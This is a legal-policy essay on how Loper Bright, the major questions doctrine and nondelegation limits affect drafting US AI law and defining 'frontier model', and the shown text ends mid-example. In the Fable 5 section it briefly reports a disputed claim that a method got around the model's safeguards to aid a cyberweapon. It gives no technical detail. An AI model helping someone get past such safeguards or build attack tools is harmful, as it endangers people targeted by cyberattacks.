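# Drafting AI legislation to survive Loper Bright and the major questions doctrine

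## How courts review an agency's rules after Loper Bright

A US federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. On technical subjects, Congress usually sets the main rule and leaves the details to an agency, such as the Department of Energy or the Department of Commerce. Lawyers call this grant of power to make binding rules or decisions a delegation, and two doctrines now limit how an agency can use it. In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended a forty-year practice under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, which the court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political significance. Anyone drafting a law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) has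 to account for both doctrines.

### From statute to lawsuit

The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, for example, authorizes the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The statute defines that term, but not in enough detail to settle every dispute about which motors it covers. In 2010 the department issued a rule that defined small motors as those with an output between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. An agency normally makes such a rule by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, takes and answers public comments, and then publishes a final rule with the force of law. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), a trade group, sued. It argued that motors of 1 to 3 horsepower were too powerful to be small, so the department was regulating products that Congress had never put under its control. If a court agrees with a challenge like this, it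 sets the rule aside.

In *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organization, used the motor case to explain what was at stake for AI. A later LawAI paper, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, also works through the case.

An AI statute would raise the same sort of question about its key terms, and Congress would have more reason to let an agency define them than it does with motors. Congress amends laws slowly because a bill has to get past more veto points than a rule does, while an agency can finish notice and comment in several months to several years. An agency can also employ people who study one technology full time, which a congressional office can rarely do because it has to cover all of public policy. Bullock thinks both considerations are especially important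 for AI, because it is poorly understood and its capabilities keep surprising people, even compared with other new technologies.

### Chevron's two steps

For four decades, disputes like NEMA's followed a fairly predictable course. *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) concerned the phrase "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The statute did not settle whether the "source" was a whole plant or a single machine within it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states treat the whole plant as one source, so a factory could avoid a permit requirement by offsetting new emissions from one machine with cuts at another.

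The Supreme Court gave judges two steps for such cases. A judge first used the ordinary tools of interpretation to decide whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the judge applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading the agency offered, even when the judge would have read the words differently. The Court presumed that when Congress leaves an ambiguity in a law that an agency administers, it wants the agency to resolve it.

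NEMA lost on this reasoning. In 2011 a federal court found the statute ambiguous about whether a motor of 1 to 3 horsepower could be "small." The court found the department's reading reasonable and upheld the rule without having to decide which reading was better.

### The court's own best reading

The justices took Loper Bright, a challenge to a fisheries rule, only to decide what to do about Chevron. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a six-justice majority, rested the decision on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies make rules and how people challenge them in court. Section 706 of that act says the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts concluded that judges therefore cannot adopt a reading they consider second best. He reasoned that a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it, and wrote of an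 agency's interpretation that "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." He also reasoned that an ambiguity is not good evidence that Congress chose the agency to resolve it, since many ambiguities are accidents.

*Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944) remains good law, so judges still give an agency's interpretation as much weight as its thoroughness, reasoning and consistency earn. An interpretation may be especially useful if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept it ever since, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise. But Skidmore never requires a judge to rule for the agency. Judges do still defer to an agency's findings of fact and policy choices, because the 1946 act provides for it. They would defer to the Energy Department's data on how much power a motor wastes, but not to its view of what "small" means.

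If the department issued its motor rule for the first time today under the same statute, it could argue that its power to prescribe standards and tests for small electric motors implies a power to define them, which the act does not expressly grant. According to LawAI's paper, that argument is probably weaker than the Chevron argument that saved the rule in 2011. If it failed, the court would choose between the department's definition and NEMA's based on which was more faithful to the statute. The department's engineers might still persuade the judge that motors up to 3 horsepower belong together, whereas in 2011 their explanation only had to be reasonable.

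The real 2010 rule is safer than this imaginary one. Roberts's opinion preserved earlier holdings that specific agency actions were lawful, and a court may not discard such a holding merely because it relied on Chevron. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists the scope of that protection among the questions the decision left open, along with how much weight "due respect" for an agency carries. Ryan Mulvey was one of the lawyers on the winning side's briefs. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, doubted that the protection was worth much, because a court that wants to drop an old Chevron ruling can always find some further fault in it, and because interpretations that nobody had yet challenged get no protection.

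### When the statute gives the agency the choice

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the decision to the agency. In that case, Roberts wrote, the judge's duty is to respect the delegation. The opinion describes the kinds of wording that have this effect:

- **Power to define a term.** The Fair Labor Standards Act exempts certain workers who provide companionship services to people unable to care for themselves, "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary".
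- **Power to complete a scheme.** Congress may authorize an agency to "fill up the details", a phrase that goes back to a case of 1825.
- **Power to act under a flexible word**, such as "reasonable" or "appropriate". The EPA, for instance, is to regulate power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

A drafter should not treat these delegations as interchangeable, because only the power to define a term gives the agency authority over what the term means. If Congress let the Energy Department set "appropriate" standards for small electric motors, the department would have latitude over how strict the standards were, but a court could still decide for itself which motors are "small."

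If Congress rewrote the motor statute to cover small electric motors "as defined by the Secretary of Energy by rule", NEMA's old argument would lose most of its force, because the court would ask whether the department stayed within its discretion instead of looking for the best meaning of the phrase. A judge would still check that the delegation is constitutional, which under current law takes little more than an "intelligible principle" in the statute to guide the agency. The judge would then determine the limits of the delegated power and check that the department used reasoned decision-making within them. A ceiling of 3 horsepower, supported by evidence, would very likely survive, though it could fall if the department gave no good explanation for choosing it. A ceiling of 500 horsepower probably would not survive, because a motor of that size isn't small, however much discretion the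 department has.

Bullock had proposed this remedy before the ruling, and suggested that Congress could use it to let the Commerce Department define "frontier model".

Kagan did not think sorting statutes this way would be easy, because judges would have to study each law to see what it delegates. She recalled that Justice Antonin Scalia had once favored Chevron because it spared courts that work and the litigation it involved.

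### What the justices and LawAI expected for AI

At oral argument in January 2024, Bullock reports, Kagan worried that ending Chevron would make the government less able to "capture the opportunities, but also meet the challenges" of AI. In her dissent, she listed the rules that will constrain AI development among the subjects on which courts would now "play a commanding role".

That prediction rests on Kagan's view that closer reading will not resolve ambiguities such as whether a certain polymer counts as a "protein" under the public health laws, or how many flights over the Grand Canyon are compatible with restoring its "natural quiet." These questions call for chemistry or a trade-off between competing goods, and agencies employ the scientists and answer to an elected president. She added that Congress had forty years to abolish Chevron by statute and did not, though she knew of two provisions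 in which it had opted out.

Roberts replied that courts had handled technical statutes well enough before 1984, with the parties and the agency there to inform them. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurrence focused more on people in disputes with the government. He argued that they are entitled to an independent judge, but Chevron required judges to adopt the government's view of the law whenever that view was reasonable. Worse, in his view, the government could replace one reasonable view with another after an election, even though Congress had not changed the statute, so people could never be sure what the law required of them. He thought this especially wrong for penal laws, where courts have traditionally resolved doubts in favor of the accused.

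His complaint is awkward for AI policy because he objects to quick revision, which is what makes an agency attractive as a regulator of AI. A company deciding whether to train a large model has good reason to want a stable definition. The majority still allows Congress to choose flexibility, but Congress must actually make that choice, which Chevron had presumed.

In May 2024, a month before the ruling, Bullock forecast "fewer and less aggressive regulations". Bullock expected suits like NEMA's to succeed more often, and expected agencies to avoid controversial readings of statutes in anticipation. The effect, Bullock thought, might be greater for AI than for other fields. LawAI argued in a later paper that Kagan's dissent "probably somewhat overstates" the decision's significance for AI, because Congress can still direct an agency to define a term. President Biden's 2023 executive order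 on AI told the Commerce Department to define which models were subject to reporting duties, and under LawAI's reasoning, a statute with a similar instruction would probably be unaffected by Loper Bright.

Bullock's forecast and the later paper's assessment differ less than they appear to. Bullock mainly predicted what would happen to agencies that rely on gaps in statutes and on old statutes, and the later paper also concludes that those agencies are worse off. Neither is based on a count of cases, so the size of the effect remains a matter of legal judgment.

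### Was a clearly written AI law ever at risk?

Clear statutory text still controls, as it did at the first step of Chevron, and Congress can still expressly delegate authority to an agency, as it could before 2024. To that extent, Loper Bright does not change how courts treat a new AI statute written in plain language, which is why careful drafting can help.

Drafters have to predict which of their words will turn out to be unclear. The motor statute defined its term, but the department still ended up in court over 3 horsepower. Prediction is harder with AI because the technology can make a careful definition obsolete within a few years. An express delegation can also be too narrow. LawAI's paper gives the example of an agency with power to update a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If a technical breakthrough made some other measure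 more informative, that power might not let the agency switch to it.

Legislators also leave things vague on purpose. Kagan noted that when rival camps in Congress could not agree, they sometimes settled on loose wording and accepted the risk of how the agency would interpret it. That interpretation would now fall to a judge. Good drafting in a future bill also doesn't help agencies that rely on existing law. The Federal Trade Commission already has some power to make rules against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", language that dates from 1938, and could aim such rules at deceptive advertising that uses AI. Bullock expected challenges to this kind of rule to be more likely to succeed without Chevron. The objection therefore holds for only some doubts, those that drafters foresee and address in the text.

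### How the ruling had fared by late 2026

Courts have used the exception for delegated discretion both for and against the government. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the Federal Communications Commission's penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon for violating the confidentiality provisions of the Communications Act. The judges read the statute for themselves and concluded that it gave the agency some discretion. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group critical of agency power, called the decision an important example of the limits of independent review.

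*Rutherford v. United States*, decided in May 2026, had the opposite result. Congress had told the US Sentencing Commission, which writes guidelines for federal judges, to describe the "extraordinary and compelling" reasons that can justify releasing a prisoner early. The commission's list allowed for certain reductions in mandatory sentences that Congress had not applied to people already in prison. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that such changes cannot qualify. The foundation's *Loper Bright Surfaces in the Supreme Court's Opinion in Rutherford* (2026) describes how Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, first worked out what the phrase could mean, with the help of dictionaries, and then found that the commission's policy statement conflicted with the statute to the extent that it differed. As in the example of the 500-horsepower motor, the commission had express power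 to describe the term but lost because the court set the term's outer limit itself, and set it narrowly.

A second sentencing case could matter more. Under the guidelines, a person who unlawfully possesses a gun faces a longer sentence if the gun can take a "large capacity magazine". The commission's commentary defines that as more than 15 rounds, and Kendrick Beaird's magazine held 17. As in the motor dispute, an agency has put a number on an adjective in the governing text, but here the text is the agency's own guideline, not a statute. In *Stinson v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court treated such commentary as generally authoritative. On April 20, 2026, the court agreed in *Beaird v. United States* (2026) to decide whether *Stinson* still states the right rule. The Justice Department sided with Beaird on that point, so the justices appointed an outside lawyer, Anthony Dick, to defend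 *Stinson*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Taps Ex-Alito Clerk To Defend Sentencing Deference* (2026).

At the argument on October 13, most of the justices seemed inclined to keep some deference. Law360 reported in *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* that some wondered whether ruling against deference would bring thousands of defendants back to court. According to Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), a commentary by an outlet hostile to the court's conservative majority, Gorsuch instead warned of "a pretty big hole" in Loper Bright, because other agencies would claim that Congress had given them similar powers. Roberts questioned whether Loper Bright was relevant, because it concerned executive agencies and statutes, while the commission sits in the judicial branch and issues advice that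 does not bind judges. Justice Samuel Alito could not see how courts would decide what "large" means without some deference to the commission's policy judgment.

The court would normally rule by the end of June 2027. If the majority adopts Roberts's distinction, a win for the commission will not help an executive agency that writes AI rules. Such an agency could rely on the decision only if the justices base it on broader grounds, such as Congress's choice to have the commission explain its own guidelines.

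## When an agency needs clear authority for a major question

Loper Bright removed an advantage agencies had when a statute was unclear. The major questions doctrine goes further and puts them at a disadvantage. A judge first decides whether the power an agency claims is "major". If it is, the judge looks for clear authorization, and the agency can lose with a reading of the statute that the judge might have accepted for a lesser power.

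### The two steps in West Virginia v. EPA

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". In its 2015 Clean Power Plan, the agency decided the best system was to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. It set limits so strict that coal plants could not meet them just by running more cleanly.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the EPA this power. The majority accepted that a shift away from coal could be a "system" in the dictionary sense. But it considered the question major because the plan would have cost billions of dollars and reorganized an industry, and because it rested on a little-used provision that the EPA had never read so broadly. Congress had also repeatedly declined to pass a similar program. At the second step, the majority found the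 phrase "best system" too vague to count as clear authorization. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress had chosen broad words on purpose and that cutting pollution was the EPA's normal work.

In West Virginia v. EPA, the Supreme Court rejected only one reading of the EPA's power to limit emissions from power plants. It left the Clean Air Act and the power itself in place. A court strikes down a grant of power only under a separate rule, the nondelegation doctrine.

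The Supreme Court has not set a dollar threshold for what makes a question major, according to the law firm Venable (2026). The plurality opinion in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the case about President Trump's tariffs, illustrates the range with a pandemic ban on evictions worth nearly $50 billion, the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans, and a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. The justices also look at how much power the government claims, which can be far more than it has used so far.

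Clear authorization is almost as hard to pin down. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case draws four considerations from earlier decisions, and Justice Gorsuch, who voted the other way, would state them in much the same terms:

- **Novelty.** Judges are suspicious when an agency finds a large new power in an old statute.
- **Past readings.** It hurts the agency if it, or its predecessors, never claimed the power before.
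- **Expertise.** A public health agency that regulates landlords is outside its field.
- **Wording.** Congress rarely grants a large power in a vague phrase or a minor provision.

Gorsuch added that these are only clues, and that an agency can do well on one and still lose. The Food and Drug Administration's job is to regulate drugs, and nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug, but the agency lost its tobacco case in 2000, partly because it had said for decades that it had no power over tobacco.

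Congress doesn't have to use any particular words. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a general power to set safety rules for healthcare facilities. The statute did not mention vaccines, but the government already required these workers to take many other precautions.

### The tariff ruling

Once a president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block, prohibit or "regulate" many dealings in foreign property, including "importation". In 2025 Trump relied on those words to put a tariff of at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

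On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. All six justices in the majority joined a section of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that uses ordinary statutory interpretation. IEEPA lists nine things a president may do, and taxing is not one of them. Many other statutes let an agency "regulate" something, but the government could not name one in which that word included a power to tax. When Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and usually sets limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for up to 150 days.

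Only Gorsuch and Justice Barrett joined the section in which Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, so it does not bind lower courts as a majority holding would. Roberts pointed out that no president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost fifty years, and that the government expected the new tariffs to cut the deficit by $4 trillion. He refused to exempt emergency statutes from the doctrine. He also refused to exempt foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to impose them to Congress alone.

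IEEPA, like the Clean Air Act, remains in force. The majority declined to say how far the power to "regulate" imports extends, and neither side disputed that a president can use the statute to stop all imports from a country.

### What each justice would want from a drafter

Gorsuch sees the doctrine as a rule that protects Congress's sole right to make federal law. He argued that an official with delegated power is like an agent acting for a principal, and that courts have long expected agents to show express permission for anything extraordinary. In one of his examples, an English case from 1786, the Company of Cutlers seized some badly made forks. Parliament had given the company broad power over its members, but the court ruled for the owner because Parliament had never expressly allowed the company to confiscate goods.

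Barrett thinks the doctrine is just a matter of reading words in context. She gave the example of a parent who hands a babysitter a credit card and says to make sure the children have fun. Two days at an amusement park with a night in a hotel would fit the instruction, but most people would not think the parent had agreed to it. Gorsuch replied that the example works only because the babysitter is an agent. The disagreement matters in practice because Barrett will not reject the most natural reading of a statute merely to keep a large decision with Congress, and she accepts less obvious signs of permission than he does.

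Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, saw no need for the major questions doctrine. She counted 99 combinations of verbs and objects in IEEPA's grant of power and noted that, apart from the one in dispute, none raises revenue. Jackson would also have consulted the committee reports, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

Kavanaugh, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito, supports the doctrine but thought the tariffs satisfied it. President Nixon's administration had defended a 10% tariff in court under the same words in an earlier statute, and in 1976 the Supreme Court had upheld President Ford's oil import fees under a power to "adjust the imports". Kavanaugh would also not apply the doctrine to foreign affairs, because Congress often intends to give presidents broad discretion there. Thomas went further in a separate dissent and argued that Congress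 may delegate its tariff power completely.

Suppose a new law told the Commerce Department to "ensure the safe development of frontier models", and the department then banned the release of any such model without a license. Gorsuch would probably reject the ban, because a broad goal is not a clear grant of power to forbid something. Barrett might accept it if the rest of the law made sense only with a licensing system, for example because it set application fees and grounds for refusal. Kagan would be the most willing to accept the broad words as written, though she would check them against the rest of the law and how Congress usually sets up licensing. Jackson would check whether the committee reports mentioned licenses. Kavanaugh would apply his four considerations, and a new law written for AI would do much better on novelty than an old one.

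A sentence saying that a developer needs a license before release should satisfy all of them on this point, and it is easy to add if Congress has agreed on licensing. Vague wording is a poor way to get licensing through a Congress that hasn't agreed on it.

Law professor Ronald Levin argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* that the doctrine now looks weaker. He calls Barrett's support "nominal at best" and notes that Roberts never suggested he would have decided the case differently without the doctrine. Levin may be right about Barrett, but the tariff vote should give drafters of domestic AI laws little comfort, because the dissenters objected mainly to how Roberts applied the doctrine and to its use in foreign affairs. Kavanaugh calls himself a strong proponent of the doctrine, and Thomas and Alito joined his opinion. Roberts and Gorsuch bring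 the total to five votes for a demanding version in domestic cases, even without Barrett.

### Should courts demand clear authority at all?

The best argument for the doctrine is that Congress finds it very hard to take power back. If a court reads a vague statute too generously, the president gains a power and can veto any bill to remove it. Gorsuch warned that under the government's reading of IEEPA, a later president could have declared a climate emergency and put tariffs on gasoline cars. He also repeated his concern for stable rules, since laws that need broad support in Congress tend to last.

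But an overly narrow reading can also last for years. Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that Congress uses broad terms on purpose, because it knows the limits of its own expertise and foresight. Courts that insist on specific permission defeat the reason for delegating. Barrett has a different worry about Gorsuch's version. She asked why judges should make it harder for Congress to delegate a power when the Constitution allows it to.

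Kagan's objection is especially strong for AI, because lawmakers may be unable to describe the danger they want an agency to address. But Congress can often specify the power an agency will need without foreseeing the threat. For example, it could let an agency halt the release of a model that poses a grave danger to public safety, whether the danger comes from cyberattacks, biological weapons or something nobody has thought of. The doctrine does more harm when the power itself is hard to foresee. If the only effective response to some future system were a kind of control that no one had considered when the law passed, the law's general language might not authorize it.

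### Old statutes and frontier AI

Without a new law, the government has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 memo, examined whether these statutes could support a full system for tracking and licensing AI hardware, the training of frontier models and their release, and its short answer was "no". It found some statutes promising for parts of that system and ranked them by likely usefulness, with the Defense Production Act first, export controls second and emergency powers, mainly IEEPA, third. The memo does not estimate how any of them would fare in court.

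The memo describes two uses of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. One is to collect information, which the act lets the president do "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on this power to make developers report on their training runs, security, and safety tests. The other is to control who gets scarce materials. In theory, the government could reserve advanced chips for companies that met its licensing conditions, though LawAI called this "unprecedentedly aggressive". The government had not used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the pandemic it used the act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, not to restrict an industry.

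The tariff ruling does little to weaken the reporting power. The act mentions collecting information, and a report burdens a developer far less than a ban. The main doubt is that past surveys were done once, while Biden's order called for continuous reports. Rationing chips to control AI would be much harder to defend because, like the tariffs, it would use an old statute for a new kind of power with very large stakes. The government would argue that national defense falls under Kavanaugh's exception, but only three justices supported that exception. The act also needs periodic renewal, and the version the memo describes ran only to September 2025.

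Roberts's opinion weakens IEEPA more directly. The memo suggested that a president could use the statute to make US companies pass safety evaluations before selling AI subscriptions abroad. That is closer to the text than a tariff, since IEEPA mentions licenses, but it would still be a new use of the statute, and a challenger would find plenty to quote in the opinion. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which might include an AI model or its answers. Courts relied on that exemption to block the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok. Congress then passed a law aimed at such apps in 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld it.

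*Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources* (Del Terzo, 2026) uses the TikTok episode as an example of how Congress can repair a weak legal basis. Del Terzo, a law student at the University of Virginia, also applies Gorsuch's reasoning to export controls. The test is whether the president would have any constitutional power left if the statute did not apply. The president had none over tariffs. The president may have some over military technology, as commander of the armed forces, but has much less over civilian chips and cloud computing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is at least more specific than IEEPA. Del Terzo notes that it ties controls to particular categories of goods and requires review by several agencies.

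Export controls now look like a safer basis for restrictions than either of the other two statutes, provided the government is controlling something that leaves the country, such as chips or a copy of a model. The Defense Production Act is still the best of the three for gathering information. None of them is a good basis for deciding which models an American company may release to Americans.

### The Fable 5 order

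On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tested the limits of export law in a letter to the AI developer Anthropic. The letter required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

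Another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department immediately impose a license requirement on one company, without notice and comment. The department had used such letters before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

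Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about those services, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person in every country.

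A more basic doubt is whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user types a question and gets an answer, and the model stays on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export law, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to regulate it. Similar legislative history counted against the EPA in *West Virginia*, although a bill still moving through Congress is weaker evidence than one that Congress has repeatedly refused to pass.

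The government could have argued that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, since a foreign lab could ask the model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this argument a stretch, because engineers can also work backward, with difficulty, from a finished program to its source code, yet export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay describes IEEPA as an even weaker basis, partly because of its exception for informational materials.

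Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public. He thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some answers from a model, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology. But that would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

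A court might have decided this without the major questions doctrine. If using a model is not an "export" in the statute's ordinary sense, the order fails under Kagan's approach as well as Gorsuch's. If the text were less clear, the government could argue that two models from one company do not raise a major question. A challenger would answer that the government was claiming the power to shut down any frontier model in the world by private letter. The government's best argument would then be national security, where Kavanaugh would not apply the doctrine and Gorsuch might apply it with less force.

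On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the department's statutory authority. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5. On June 30, he ended the remaining restrictions, 18 days after the order began, writing in a letter that a license was "no longer required" (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Courts often dismiss a suit once the government withdraws the challenged action, so this one may never produce a ruling on whether access to a model is an export.

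### Does licensing need a new statute?

Rozenshtein concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should write a licensing law with real standards and a defined process. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something similar days before the letter arrived. He wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

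The Fable 5 order is also evidence that the government can do a lot without such a law. One letter on doubtful authority took two models off the market worldwide, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill may prefer negotiating to suing. On the day of the partial exemption, another AI developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Officials may also have better options under existing law than the June letter. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could publish a control based on the technical features of dangerous models, so that every developer would know which models were covered. That would address the secrecy and the focus on one company, but it would not settle whether remote use is an export.

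These methods can work for a few weeks, or for as long as companies cooperate. They are much less suited to a permanent system, because a developer that is refused a license has a strong reason to sue, and the government would have to defend a large new power under a statute that does not mention it. Reporting rules, conditions on federal contracts and controls on sending chips abroad can probably go ahead under existing law. The case for a new statute is strongest for a general requirement that developers get permission before releasing a model at home, where the government can't rely on the foreign-affairs arguments that at least gave the Fable 5 order a chance.

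## Writing a definition of "frontier model" that an agency can update

A law that requires a license before release has to identify the models that need one, and any test Congress writes today will become outdated. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recommends that Congress put a general definition in the statute and expressly authorize a named agency to define the term in more detail and keep the definition current.

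President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, followed this pattern. Its general definition covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The order told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed" the "technical conditions" that would trigger reporting duties. Until the department did so, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

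Agencies act faster than Congress and have more expertise, but a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is immune to several kinds of lawsuit that can defeat an agency's rule. An agency can generally clarify a statutory definition but not override it, so a mistake in Congress's wording can defeat the agency's later updates.

### What the definition should measure

Lawmakers favor training compute because a developer can estimate it before training and a regulator can check it afterward. But compute is only a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are themselves a proxy for risk, the hardest of the three to measure. Capability tests come closer to what lawmakers care about, but good tests are hard to design, and nobody can run them until the model exists. They therefore suit a law about releasing models better than one about training them.

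LawAI also describes a definition based on unfamiliarity, modeled on the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA keeps a list of known chemicals, and a company needs permission to make anything that isn't on it. An AI law could likewise cover each model until regulators understand its abilities, though someone would still have to decide which models count as understood.

Export controls on supercomputers show how a technical definition can fail. In the 1990s the US government defined a supercomputer by how many operations per second it could theoretically perform. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

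Training compute could also become a less reliable measure of a model's capability. Better methods let developers build capable models with fewer operations, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes companies improving their models by having them reason at greater length when they answer. A training compute threshold does not count the computation used for that reasoning.

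An agency that could only change the number could have handled the first failure of the supercomputer rules but not the second. Congress could avoid that problem by granting a very broad power, but LawAI objects that unelected officials would then decide which models to regulate, and that the grant could conflict with the major questions doctrine or the nondelegation doctrine. In a separate blog post, LawAI suggested that defining "frontier AI" could be a major question in some regulatory settings.

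### How much guidance the Constitution requires

The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not transfer that power to anyone else. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether a statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Most statutes meet this test easily. The Court has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest" and to set "just and reasonable" rates. It has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. One let the president ban shipments of petroleum products but gave no criterion for when he should.

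Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter standard in his dissent in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress would have to make "all the relevant policy decisions" and leave agencies only the details. LawAI thinks that if the Court adopted something like this, a statute might need to include real guidance on how to define "frontier model", especially if a very large regulatory scheme depended on the definition. Roberts and Thomas joined the dissent, and Alito and Kavanaugh also showed interest in revisiting the nondelegation doctrine. Notice & Comment's *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future* points out that this made five possible votes.

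In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a 1996 law that makes telecommunications carriers pay into a fund subsidizing service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission decides how much the carriers owe, and the challengers argued that Congress had given away its power to tax. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices including Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett, kept the Court's existing test for delegating power to agencies. She wrote that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and must give more guidance for actions that affect the whole economy than for a narrow technical definition.

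Part of Kagan's opinion is especially useful for drafting an AI definition. The 1996 law describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service, which the commission sets periodically as technology advances. The challengers said this let the commission redefine the program as it liked. Kagan answered that if Congress had promised a landline in every home, the program would have become obsolete long ago, and that the commission could still fund only services that were essential, widely used and affordable. She treated each as a separate requirement, although the statute tells the commission only to "consider" some of them. Gorsuch, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, saw a "primordial soup" of factors that the commission could balance however it wanted.

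Kavanaugh wrote in a concurrence that the end of Chevron and the major questions doctrine had already eased many of the concerns about broad delegations. Notice & Comment expects the Court to keep its current nondelegation test for now, and any tightening would more likely require more guidance for larger powers. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Supreme Court described the power to fill in the details of statutes through rules as "executive through and through", which makes it harder to argue that an agency is legislating whenever it fills in a definition. According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, Gorsuch wrote separately to urge his colleagues to use the nondelegation doctrine, among others.

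His diagnosis has some support outside the Court, but his remedy has less. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Huq & Ginsburg on Congressional Power* (2026), Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg agree that Congress's weakness as a lawmaker is a defect in American democracy. They argue that reviving the nondelegation doctrine would not fix it, because the likely causes are how Congress organizes its work and electoral incentives.

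### Five clauses and a model that needs little compute

LawAI tests a delegation by imagining that, ten years after a licensing law passes, someone invents a new kind of AI that reaches cutting-edge capability with little training compute. Suppose such a model takes 10^24 operations to train, and the Commerce Department wants its developer to get a license before release. The five clauses below are illustrative, and three of them adapt real texts.

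> A frontier model is an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Under this clause the developer needs no license. If the department issued a rule that covered the model anyway, a court would almost certainly set it aside, and would have done so under Chevron too, because the words are unambiguous. The definition delegates nothing, so nobody can bring a nondelegation challenge to it, but only Congress can change it to cover the model.

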